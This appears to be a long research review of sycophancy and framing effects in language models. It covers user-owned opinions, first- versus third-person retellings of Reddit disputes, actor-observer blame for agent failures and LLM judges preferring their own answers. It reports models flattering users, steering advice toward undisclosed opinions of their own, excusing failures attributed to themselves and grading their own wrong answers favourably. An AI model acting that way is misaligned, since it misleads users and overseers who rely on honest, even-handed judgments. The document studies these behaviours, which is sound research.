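gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer).

The push is how much the suggestion reduces this gap, and the model adopts the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. For example, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 90% and the suggested one 5% has a gap of about 2.9. At 60% and 20%, the gap is about 1.1. A push of 2 would change the model's answer in the second case but not in the first. So a more confident model can look less sycophantic even though the user's opinion shifts it just as much.

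Mentioning an answer also pushed the model towards it. The neutral sentence "One of the listed options is X" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's support for X. In pretrained models, the user's opinion and the professor's each added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of the mention. Later training raised this to between two and four units in three of the five model families. *When Truth Is Overridden* avoids this particular problem when it compares "I believe" with "they believe", because both prompts mention the answer.

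Shapira and colleagues ran the most recent direct test of ownership, using the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They attributed the same wrong answer to the user, a neutral third party or an apparently credible source. Models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from the neutral third party, but a credible source had much more influence than either. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

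| Study | Newer models tested | Whose opinion |
|---|---|---|
| *When Truth Is Overridden* | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | The user or another person, with matched expertise |
| Dubois and colleagues | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The user, as "I" or "the user" |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3.3, Qwen3 | The user only |
| Seo and colleagues | Llama 4, Gemma 4, Qwen3, Ministral 3 | The user, "we", a friend, an expert, an article or ChatGPT |
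| Yao and colleagues | OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 | The user, a stranger or a professor |
| Shapira and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | The user, a neutral third party or a credible source |

Ownership thus still affects models much newer than the seven in the first experiment. It seems to matter more than a user's claims of expertise, but less than the credibility of an outside source or whether the user asks a question or makes a claim.

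### When an opinion is evidence

Some movement towards a stated opinion is reasonable, because people are often right. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives A an 80% chance and B a 20% chance. The user says B. If people like this user are right a fraction r of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the model's, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of B = old odds of B × r / (1 − r).

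The old odds of B are 0.25. If r is 0.7, the chance of B should rise from 20% to about 37%, and the model should still answer A. If r is 0.9, it should rise to about 69%, and the model should switch to B. A model that never updated would be ignoring useful information.

*BASIL* (2025) compared models' estimates with this standard. Before the experimenters added social pressure, some models already overreacted to the evidence, and agreeing with the user increased their error. Others underreacted, and agreeing with the user nearly always reduced their error, though only by accident. A shift towards the user therefore doesn't by itself show that the model's judgment became worse.

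Seo and colleagues also found that, averaged over topics and models, an incorrect opinion changed 19.5% of right answers to wrong ones, while a correct opinion changed 52.8% of wrong answers to right ones. The second rate may be higher because the models were less confident in their wrong answers.

Bayes' rule can justify giving weight to an opinion, but if a user and a stranger are equally reliable, their opinions should have equal weight. *When Truth Is Overridden* gave them matching descriptions, so its 14-point gap is hard to defend as a rational use of evidence. A gap could be reasonable when the user has better information than the stranger, as Nadia might about who wrote which chapter of her report.

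First-person wording doesn't always make a model more agreeable. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) tested whether models could acknowledge that a person holds a false belief, which doesn't require endorsing it. Models were right 80.7% of the time when the belief was stated in the third person but only 54.4% when it was in the first person, probably because they corrected the user's mistake instead of confirming that the user believed it.

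Low sycophancy can also be a sign of stubbornness. In a test by Shapira and colleagues, where half of the suggested answers were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a reliable source, Opus 5's rate was still only 27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

The same researchers tested whether models agree with users in order to please them. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief influenced the model's answer about equally in both cases, which counts against the idea that models flatter whoever will read the answer. However, in both cases the researchers also told the model that its score depended only on being correct, which may have discouraged flattery. Preference training could also have produced a general tendency to agree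 with users, regardless of who will see the answer.

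## How models judge a dispute told by one side or by an outsider

Disputes have no answer key, so researchers who study how models judge them either use a crowd's verdict as the standard or compare a model's answers with one another. They have found that retelling a dispute in the third person changes many individual verdicts, but in both directions, so models blame the narrator only slightly more often, if at all. There is little evidence that the new verdicts are better.

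### Borrowing verdicts from Reddit

Most of the disputes come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters use one of five labels to blame the writer, the other party, everyone or no one, or to ask for more information. The posts are useful because they describe real conflicts in people's own words and come with a human verdict.

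That verdict is a weak standard. Researchers usually take it from the top-ranked comment, which doesn't show how divided the readers were. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) showed 200 Americans a selection of posts where the top comment and a language model had both blamed the writer. Participants agreed only 62% of the time, and 27% of the time they thought the writer was not in the wrong.

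The commenters also hear only the writer's side of the dispute. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, add that Reddit's users have particular cultural and social backgrounds and that the boundaries between the labels are blurred. Old posts and their verdicts may also have been in the models' pretraining data. To reduce that risk, van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025.

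### Siding with whoever tells the story

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, the best-known test that uses these posts, to detect sycophancy in personal advice. The paper defines social sycophancy as protecting too much of a user's "face", the self-image a person tries to maintain in front of others. The original version of the test applies four measures to 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and a fifth, moral endorsement, to the Reddit posts. The table gives averages for eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

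| Measure | What the answer does | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language | Hedges, or suggests instead of advising | 87% | 20% |
| Indirect action | Recommends only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting framing | Goes along with the user's assumptions | 90% | 60% |
| Moral endorsement | Clears a writer whom the top comment blamed | 42% | the standard |

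In one post, the writer left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top comment blamed the writer, but GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up. The rate of moral endorsement ranged from 18% to 65% across models.

The 42% average is not an error rate. If people cleared the writer in more than a quarter of survey answers about cases where Reddit and a model both blamed the writer, some of the models' disagreements with Reddit are probably reasonable. The average also doesn't show that models favoured the user, because they might have been just as lenient towards a stranger.

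A later version of ELEPHANT tested this more directly by giving models each side's account of the same conflict. In 48% of cases, the models told both the party at fault and the wronged party that they were not in the wrong. This is better evidence that models take the user's side, since it compares two of a model's own answers. It is not conclusive, because a model might actually judge that neither party did wrong, and the two accounts may emphasise different facts. For example, Owen might begin his with the errors he found in Nadia's draft.

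Cheng and colleagues also found that some kinds of social sycophancy were hard to remove by changing the prompt or by fine-tuning. They found that the preference data used to train models rewards social sycophancy, so more training on the same kind of data could easily make it worse.

A more basic problem with third-person rewriting is that it does not always make the user an outsider. According to Isley and colleagues, the later version of ELEPHANT notes that some models responded to a third-person story as if its events had happened to the user. They saw the same behaviour in GPT-5, but not in the four models they went on to study.

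Even when rewriting works as intended, a higher score may not mean better judgment. Suppose a model clears 42 of 100 writers whom the crowd blamed and 90 of 100 whom the crowd cleared, so it agrees with the crowd on 58 + 90 = 148 of the 200 posts. If it clears 30 and 78 after reading third-person versions, it still agrees on 70 + 78 = 148. The score on the first group would improve by 12 points, but only because the model had become harsher to both groups. Researchers can check for this with ELEPHANT, which includes 2,000 posts of each kind, but not with a test that uses only posts where the crowd blamed the writer.

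### Retelling the story in the third person

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared third-person retelling with other changes to a post. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash make 11 edits to each of their posts while keeping the conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and agreed that the conflict was unchanged in all of them. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then chose one of the five verdicts for each version. The table shows how often a model's verdict differed from the one it usually gave the original post.

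| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant detail added, altered or removed | 7.5% |
| Persuasive sentence added | 10.8% |
| First person, without Reddit's wording | 21.3% |
| Third person | 27.3% |

When asked about each original post three times, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 8.3% of the posts. The irrelevant edits changed verdicts no more often than this repetition did, but rewriting the posts in the third person clearly changed them more often.

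However, the third row of the table suggests that much of this had little to do with perspective. In that version, the writer still said "I" and asked "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question, yet more than a fifth of the verdicts changed. Both retellings also came with new instructions and new answer labels, such as "main person at fault" in place of Reddit's. Such changes can alter verdicts by themselves. Moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt while keeping the original post changed 22.5% of verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%. The fairest estimate of the third person's effect is therefore the six-point difference between the last two rows, not the full 27.3%.

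Many of the changes were also minor. Across the two retellings, 45% of the changed verdicts did not alter whether the narrator was to blame, for example when a model blamed both parties after previously blaming only the narrator. The models switched from clearing the narrator to blaming them in 1,852 cases and did the reverse in 1,254. The retellings therefore made verdicts slightly harsher on the narrator, with a net shift of about 600 out of roughly 23,000, or less than 3%. More noticeably, the models blamed one person alone less often and blamed everyone or no one more often.

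The study measures how verdicts changed but doesn't test whether the third-person verdicts were closer to the crowd's, so we can't say that they were more accurate. The models did sound more certain in their third-person verdicts, using fewer words such as "perhaps" and more such as "clearly". Users may therefore trust these verdicts more without having a better reason to.

Persuasive sentences in which narrators denied fault made models blame the narrator alone slightly more often, by 1.9 percentage points across all posts. Simple flattery can't explain this. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody, but three of the four blamed him when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault. Models may take self-doubt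 as a sign of honesty and self-defence as a sign of dishonesty, as many people would.

When the models received only the post, with no request for a verdict, the proportion of answers blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2% in a sample balanced across the four kinds of blame. Some of this fall may be measurement error, because another model had to infer the verdict from each free-form answer and may have missed politely worded criticism. In a check against human raters, that model reported "no verdict" for 40% of answers, compared with 15% to 19% for the humans.

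### Separating the verdict from the tone

Isley and colleagues argue that several common measures of sycophancy partly measure politeness. Such a measure would score "You were wrong to replace her chapter, though I can see you were worried about the deadline" as more sycophantic than "You were wrong, and you know it", although both give the same verdict. The researchers compared three of the ELEPHANT measures and a similar measure of positivity with conversational receptiveness, the use of language that shows willingness to engage with another person's view. Receptive speakers hedge, acknowledge the other person's perspective and mention points of agreement, but they don't have to change their minds.

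Among answers that told a Reddit poster they were in the wrong, the more receptive ones tended to score higher for sycophancy (r = 0.64). To test whether receptiveness caused the higher scores, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite human comments to be more receptive without changing their verdicts. The sycophancy scores rose sharply, even though a second model judged that 97.9% of the verdicts were unchanged.

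Some of the original scores were also wrong. One commenter blamed the writer of a post and said that the writer's sister had a right to grieve. ELEPHANT's automatic judge scored this comment as emotional validation of the writer, although the sympathy was for the sister.

Survey participants mostly preferred the gentler answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals. The difference was 1.66 among participants who thought the writer was in the wrong, so the preference wasn't limited to those who sided with the writer. For answers written by models, which were already more receptive, the difference was only 0.13. Participants also thought writers would be more likely to listen to the receptive version, but the experiment didn't test whether writers did.

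To measure changes in the verdict itself, the researchers retold 200 posts in the third person, calling the writer "Person A". Each model answered both versions freely. A language model then judged whether the two answers assigned the writer the same fault for the act in question, ignoring differences in warmth, hedging and severity. A pair scored 1 if the first-person answer was more lenient, 0 if the third-person answer was, and ½ if they agreed. If a is the share of pairs in which the first-person answer was more lenient and b is the share in which the third-person answer was, the average score is

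a + ½(1 − a − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

A score above 0.5 therefore means a model is more lenient to a user than to Person A. The table's last column gives each score as the difference a − b.

| Model | Score | Net leniency towards the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | −6 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | −2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.50 | 0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.56 | 12 points |

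Only Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the four, favoured the user. The other three judged the narrator no more harshly in the third-person version, and Claude may have been slightly kinder. The researchers did not test which verdict was more accurate, because they consider the crowd's verdict too uncertain to treat as the truth.

The score measures whether a model leans towards the user on average, not how often its verdict changes. A model that was more lenient to the user in 20% of cases and more lenient to Person A in another 20% would score exactly 0.5, despite changing its verdict in 40% of cases. The paper describes a score of 0.5 as invariance, but that score doesn't establish that the model's judgment is unaffected by framing.

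The score also depends on what counts as the same verdict. One user had called a friend's political opinion stupid. The answer to his first-person account said plainly that he was in the wrong, while the answer to the third-person version called Person A only "slightly" wrong and defended much of his position. The automatic judge treated these as the same verdict because both criticised the insult. Isley and colleagues deliberately chose a difficult example and acknowledge that others might classify it differently.

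They also found that a model's tone can be changed without changing its verdict, but not just by asking. When they told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, so a slight leniency towards Person A became a clear leniency towards the user. Gemini's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When they instead had each model write its ordinary answer and then revise only the tone, both became much more receptive, but their scores barely moved (to 0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini). Models seem better able to deliver a verdict kindly if they settle on it first.

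### Why the results look contradictory

One study finds that third-person retelling changes more than a quarter of verdicts, while another finds almost no effect. The results differ mainly because the first study counts every change, while the second counts only the net change, after changes in opposite directions cancel out.

We can put the two on the same scale. In the retellings by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, models newly blamed the narrator in about 8.0% of all judgments and newly cleared the narrator in about 5.4%. Using these as a and b gives

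½ + ½(0.080 − 0.054) ≈ 0.51.

This is close to the scores of the newer models. The comparison is rough because it combines the first-person and third-person retellings and counts only changes in whether the narrator was to blame. But it suggests that even the models in the earlier study, though their verdicts were unstable, had little overall bias towards the narrator of the kind that retelling can reveal.

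Other differences between the studies probably matter too. The earlier study changed the answer labels along with the story, and counted a move from "the narrator is to blame" to "both are to blame" as a new verdict. Isley and colleagues would usually treat those two verdicts as the same if both criticised what the narrator did. Their study also used newer models and only posts where the crowd had blamed the writer. Nobody has yet varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

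The 48% figure from ELEPHANT needs a separate explanation because it concerns a different change. A third-person retelling of Nadia's story still contains only what Nadia chose to mention. "Nadia gathered the data" is no fairer to Owen than "I gathered the data" if both leave out his reasons for replacing the chapter. A model could ignore pronouns and still side with whoever told the story, because it treats the account as true. Replacing the pronouns can therefore remove a bias towards the user, but it can't add the other side's account.

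### Judging by a character's values

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) finds that models perform worse when a scenario is written in the first person. It cites Grossmann and Kross's research on self-distancing as a reason to expect a difference, since first-person framing might make a scenario "feel more personally relevant to the model". It is one of the few experiments on models that draw directly on the human findings, but it measures neither wise reasoning nor agreement with a crowd.

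The researchers collected 345 high-stakes dilemmas, mostly from websites on medical, business and media ethics. In one, a psychiatrist considers training to provide hormone therapy to his transgender patients. The training would improve their access to treatment, but they might become less open with him because he could refuse it. For each dilemma, the researchers wrote 11 descriptions of a "Character A" with particular values, such as someone who cares about access to treatment above all. The model has to answer yes, no or ambiguous to whether Character A would find the action acceptable.

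The description states the character's priorities, so the question has a fairly clear answer, and human annotators agreed on it almost perfectly. A correct answer means that the model applied the character's values, not that those values or the decision were good.

Performance fell significantly when the researchers replaced their usual third-person questions with first-person ones (p < 0.001). This means the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, not that it is large. Unlike the Reddit studies, this one links the third person to greater accuracy, but only in this narrow sense. It doesn't show whether models became harsher, because it has no narrator asking to be cleared of blame.

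To understand the drop, Lee and colleagues looked at how easily a character description could steer a model from one value to another. Suppose 0 means that a model always favours safety and 1 means that it always favours self-esteem. If its answers average 0.4 without a character and 0.1 with a character who puts safety first, then

steerability towards safety = (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.75,

so the model has moved three-quarters of the way. For most pairs of values, models were easier to steer in the third person. One exception was steering towards safety over self-esteem, where the first person worked better. The researchers suggest that developers emphasise safety in training, so first-person wording may bring out a preference the model already has.

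That explanation could apply more widely. First-person wording may lead a model to answer with its own trained preferences rather than the character's. This somewhat resembles self-immersion, because in both, one's own view interferes with taking someone else's. But unlike the usual explanation of Solomon's paradox, this one doesn't require a personal stake in the decision.

The same dataset may help explain why Reddit verdicts are so unstable. When a character valued both sides equally, the correct answer was "ambiguous". GPT-5 gave that answer 24% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 51%, compared with 96% for two people who tried a sample. Models often choose a side when the considerations are balanced, and a small change in wording may then be enough to make them choose the other. This would fit van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that verdicts changed least when a model had blamed only the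 other party and most when it had blamed both parties or neither. However, the two studies used different tasks, so the connection is speculative.

### Whose opinion the user receives

A model that resists the user's view may be promoting its own. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (*Advising or Convincing?*, 2026) tested six models on 220 questions with no agreed answer, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. They first made each model pick a side and treated that as the model's own position. Then, in new conversations, a user leaned towards one side or the other and asked for help thinking the question through.

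The request had two versions. In the hypothetical version, the user had been asked a general question, such as whether it is acceptable to stand up as soon as a plane lands. In the advice version, the user's own plane had just landed and the user was deciding whether to stand up. The versions differed in who faced the decision, but the user stated a preference in both.

Two other models scored each answer from −4 to +4, with positive numbers favouring the advising model's own side. Let s₁ be the score when the user agrees with the model and s₂ the score when the user disagrees. Then

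own influence = (s₁ + s₂) / 2,
user influence = (s₁ − s₂) / 2.

In the hypothetical version of the aeroplane question, GPT-5.6 Terra judged it unacceptable to stand up at once. Its advice scored 3.5 when the user agreed and 4.0 when the user disagreed. The model's own influence was therefore 3.75 and the user's was −0.25, so the advice hardly depended on the user's opinion.

The models differed greatly on policy questions. The table gives their averages for the hypothetical version.

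| Model | Own influence | User influence | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Three models mostly adopted the user's position, Grok often argued for its own, and Claude and Muse usually declined to give a verdict. The models argued for their own views most strongly on moral questions and least on policy. The subject made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Terra, which largely followed users on policy but showed no net leniency towards them in the Reddit disputes.

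When the decision was the user's own, the user's influence fell by about half a point on average, while the models' own influence stayed about the same. We would expect the user's influence to rise if models flattered people more when their personal choices were at stake. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that models may be more careful when a real decision depends on the answer. The questions have no correct answers, so these results don't show that the advice was more accurate in either version. They also don't show that models were harsher, because the user was usually choosing what to do, not asking for a verdict on past behaviour.

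A model's opinion can affect advice without the user noticing. In the hypothetical version, models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of answers when they disagreed with it, compared with 16% when they agreed. In 85% of these critical answers, they did not mention having a view. Claude disclosed its view most often, in 42% of its critical answers. Muse never did, although it took a strong side on 73% of the policy questions when forced to choose.

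For the three models whose parameters are public, the researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect whether the model agreed with the position in the prompt. On policy questions, the probe identified Ministral's own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's answers almost always followed the user. When the researchers pushed the internal state away from the model's own side, the advice from Ministral and Qwen reversed, while Muse's barely changed. The internal state that the probe detects therefore helps produce the advice in Ministral and Qwen, although the probe may also be detecting something broader than an opinion on the question.

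These results suggest that a verdict can be independent of the user without being more objective. When users asked whether governments should cancel student debt on a large scale, all six of Grok's replies began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Grok was giving its own opinion on a contested question, and it almost never told users that this was an opinion.

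## How models judge their own actions and another agent's

Tests in which a model judges its own action, or one that a prompt says it took, come closest to the human experiments on self-distancing. Models attribute a failure to outside causes more often when the prompt says it was theirs, but ownership doesn't always make them defensive. When they play a person whose opinion is under attack, they give up the opinion more readily than they predict that person would. Models also prefer their own wrong answers when grading, though much of this seems to come from poor grading rather than favouritism.

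### Excuses and blame in people

In 1972 the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own actions by the situation and other people's by character. For example, a man who arrives late blames the traffic, while his colleague thinks he is lazy. Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found almost no sign of this actor-observer asymmetry on average, although textbooks present it as well established. *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, Knobe and Nelson, 2007) reports that the average effect was between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on the method, and that correcting for publication bias reduced it to zero. The asymmetry appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones. It was larger (0.32) in the 20 studies that analysed explanations in people's own words, but Malle, Knobe and Nelson found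 no sign of it in six new studies of such explanations. *How people explain their own and others' behavior* found part of the pattern. Observers mentioned a person's disposition more often than actors did (99 explanations against 47), but the two groups did not differ on every kind of situational explanation.

### One failure, two roles

Li, Wu and colleagues tested models for the asymmetry in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026). They had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of tasks failed by an AI agent, a model that carries out work as well as answering questions, and made the cause of each failure deliberately debatable. In one record, someone asks the agent to "clean up" a code file, and it deletes functions that look unused. The request was vague, but the agent could also have asked for clarification. The agent works for a human in half of the records and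 carries out another agent's plan in the other half.

Each model read every record twice, once as the actor, told that it was the agent and that the work was "performed by YOU", and once as the observer, reviewing another agent's work. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause, meaning a fault of the agent, and an external one, such as a vague request. The table shows how often the choice depended on the role. In the classic pattern, a model chooses the external cause as the actor and the internal cause as the observer. In the reverse pattern, these choices are swapped.

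| Model | Classic, human's task | Reverse, human's task | Classic, agent's plan | Reverse, agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 1% | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 1% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 1% | 23% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 2% | 31% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 29% | 4% | 29% | 3% |
| QwQ 32B | 18% | 3% | 25% | 4% |

Some of these changes may be random, and Li and colleagues don't report how often verdicts changed when the role stayed the same. But random changes should go in both directions about equally. The classic pattern is more common in all 12 comparisons, so the role seems to have had a real effect.

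It is less clear that ownership caused the difference. The observer was also a reviewer, whose job is to find faults, so the prompts changed the model's task as well as whose work it was judging. A cleaner experiment would make the model a reviewer both times and change only whose work it reviewed. The models also hadn't done any of the work, so the original experiment measured how they responded to being told they had.

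The comparison also doesn't show which role gave the fairer verdict. When the agent worked for a human, GPT-5.1 blamed the agent in both roles 94% of the time, but this consistency could reflect a bias in favour of the human. In line with the classic pattern, *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models can rate an action more favourably when it appears to be their own.

### Training both roles on the evidence

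Li and colleagues then trained a model to overcome the asymmetry, using a method they call dialectical alignment. They needed failures with a known cause, so they used two existing sets of questions: FinQA, which covers financial reports, and Spider, whose questions are answered from databases. For each question, a retrieval program collected evidence, and a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, used it to work out an answer. They then labelled each case by comparing the evidence and answer with the correct ones.

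| Evidence | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Right or wrong | External fault |
| Complete | Wrong | Internal fault |
| Complete | Right | No fault |

For every question, GPT-5.1 wrote two examples of reasoning, one as a defensive actor and one as a critical reviewer. Each example starts with the reaction expected of that role (the thesis), checks it against the evidence (the antithesis) and reaches a verdict (the synthesis). When evidence is missing, for instance, the reviewer first calls the answer completely wrong, then notices the gap and clears the agent. The actor first complains about the evidence, then checks its own work and reaches the same verdict. GPT-5.1 had access to the true cause, so it could end both examples with the correct verdict.

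The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on these examples and then used reinforcement learning. In this phase the model writes eight responses to each prompt, and the algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The score is

reward = format + 2 × attribution + 4 × answer,

where the three terms reward following the three-step format, naming the right cause and answering the original question correctly.

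Nothing in this formula compares the actor's verdict with the observer's. The training rewards each verdict for matching the evidence, and agreement follows only indirectly. Two verdicts on the same case can differ only if at least one is wrong, so

rate of disagreement ≤ actor's error rate + observer's error rate.

Consistency training, by contrast, usually uses one of the model's own answers as the target for the others. Dialectical alignment has the advantage of not having to assume that either role judges better. But it needs cases with a known cause, and the cause of Nadia's quarrel isn't known.

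### What the training improved

The next table compares versions of Qwen3 4B. Accuracy is how often the model named the right cause, and asymmetry is how often it showed the classic pattern.

| Version | FinQA accuracy | FinQA asymmetry | Spider accuracy | Spider asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, two roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Untrained, three-step prompt | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
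| Fine-tuning only | 67.7% | 12.4% | 61.2% | 10.6% |
| Both phases, no attribution reward | 65.5% | 16.8% | 56.3% | 27.2% |
| Full training | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

Asking for the three steps helped even without training. Reinforcement learning more than halved the remaining asymmetry on FinQA but hardly changed it on Spider.

The version without the attribution reward was first fine-tuned on the paired examples, then rewarded during reinforcement learning for the right format and final answer. Its asymmetry was higher than after fine-tuning alone, and on Spider it was higher than in the untrained model. Training a model to get answers right may therefore undo some of what it has learned about judging failures evenly. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so this needs confirmation.

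Even after full training, switching the role changed 12.4% of verdicts on FinQA and 21.9% on Spider, counting changes in either direction. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an untrained model with about 30 billion parameters, changed 25.0% of its verdicts on Spider, and its classic asymmetry (10.4%) was almost the same as the trained model's.

The two roles also often agreed on the wrong cause. If the accuracy figures average the two roles, the trained model was wrong 28.8% of the time on FinQA. Verdicts that changed with the role can account for at most 12.4 points of that error, so both roles must have given the same wrong verdict in at least 16% of cases. The same calculation gives about 17% for Spider.

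The trained model's 61.4% accuracy on Spider is also unimpressive because nothing had gone wrong in 672 of the 1,034 evaluation cases. If the reported accuracy covers all 1,034, a model that always answered "no fault" would score higher, at 65%, and its verdict would never depend on its role. The FinQA result is more convincing because the most common label there covers only 42% of cases.

The researchers tested the model on questions it had not trained on, including a separate FinQA test set of 1,147 cases. They also gave the FinQA-trained model their 200 debatable records, which cover very different work, such as translation and customer service. When the agent was following another agent's plan, the classic asymmetry was 11%, compared with 29% for the untrained model. This is good evidence that the training carried over to new subjects. But the roles were still actor and observer, as in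 training, and the researchers didn't test whether the model would treat a user's opinion and a stranger's more evenly.

In the records with a human, the trained model blamed the agent less often than any other model in the comparison. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied on evidence instead of favouring the user. But these failures have no correct explanation to check its answers against, so it may just have become more inclined to blame the user.

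They conclude that the method doesn't harm task performance, but they measured performance only on the two kinds of task used in training, where the score for final answers rose from 62.0 to 72.1 on FinQA and from 54.7 to 63.5 on Spider. They report no test of general knowledge, writing or other abilities, so we don't know whether those suffered. The closest they came to a wider test was a simulated negotiation, in which a seller that reflected in the three steps earned $168 in total, compared with $164 for one that reflected only on its own performance. Discussing its performance with a reviewer helped the seller only when a synthesis followed. Without the synthesis it earned $135, less than the $157 it earned with no reflection at all.

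### Changing one's own mind and predicting another's

Chen, Chen and Li (2026) found in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* that models did not cling to an opinion presented as their own. This suggests that models do not generally defend whatever a prompt calls theirs. The researchers built 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. Each pair contained one reply that had persuaded the poster and one to the same post that had not.

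Eight models judged every reply in two roles. In the first-person role, the model acted as the poster and decided whether the reply had changed its view. In the observer role, it predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view. All eight accepted fewer replies as observers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the largest drop.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | As the poster | As an observer |
|---|---|---|
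| Accepted a reply that had failed | 37.6% | 8.6% |
| Rejected a reply that had worked | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| All errors | 45.6% | 46.8% |

Half of the replies had worked, so these figures imply that the model accepted about 80% of replies as the poster and 20% as an observer. Its accuracy was similar in both roles and not much better than chance. Taking the observer's role changed its errors from mostly accepting replies that had failed to mostly rejecting replies that had worked.

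Gemini's two sets of judgments differed 59% of the time, and its acceptance rate fell by about 59 points, so nearly every change must have been from acceptance to rejection. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, by contrast, the verdicts changed in both directions.

GLM-4.7 was the most consistent model, with 90% agreement between its two roles. When the researchers repeated the first-person experiment with different random seeds, agreement between GLM-4.7's runs was at least 86.7%, so changing its role made little more difference than rerunning the experiment. Agreement between Gemini's repeated runs was at least 96.2%, so random variation can't explain its 41% agreement between roles.

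Chen, Chen and Li suggest that a model playing the poster gives in to the challenger much as a sycophantic model gives in to a user. They also note that people tend to show the opposite pattern, believing persuasive messages affect others more than themselves. But the model answers a different question in each version. A person might find an argument convincing and still doubt that a stubborn stranger would accept it, so different answers aren't necessarily inconsistent. To isolate the effect of ownership, researchers could ask for a prediction both times and tell the model in one version that the poster was an earlier copy of itself.

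A model thus makes excuses for a failure attributed to it but readily abandons an opinion attributed to it. Perhaps it plays whatever part the prompt suggests, such as an employee under criticism or a forum member who has asked to be persuaded. Neither study tests this explanation, but it would account for both results without assuming that the model has an interest to protect.

### Telling someone about their cake

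Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the user from the model more clearly in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*. In their scenario, someone who has baked a cake asks an expert how it tasted. The model receives the expert's private star rating of the cake and picks one of eight replies, such as "not amazing". In the first-person version, the expert is the user, who asks "What should I say?" In the second-person version, the expert is the model, and in the third-person version, the expert is a named stranger.

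The researchers then estimated what each model's choices gave weight to, using the formula

value of a reply = a × information + b × kindness + c × impression,

where the last term covers how honest or kind the speaker wants to appear. Models that reasoned before answering generally tried to appear more informative, and instructions to make the baker feel good pushed all the models towards appearing kind.

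Murthy and colleagues averaged these results over the three versions and didn't separately report the effect of whose opinion it was, so we can't tell from the study whether a model is more tactful on its own behalf than on a user's. Someone could find out by analysing the same answers version by version.

### Grading its own answers

Developers often use one model to grade the answers of others, and many studies have found that such judges favour their own answers. This self-preference may be a bias, but a strong model that prefers its own work may also be right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by using mathematics, factual and programming questions whose answers they could check. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to offset any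 tendency to favour whichever answer came first.

The models that were better at a task were also better judges of it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When strong models preferred their own answers, they were usually right. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86% of the time.

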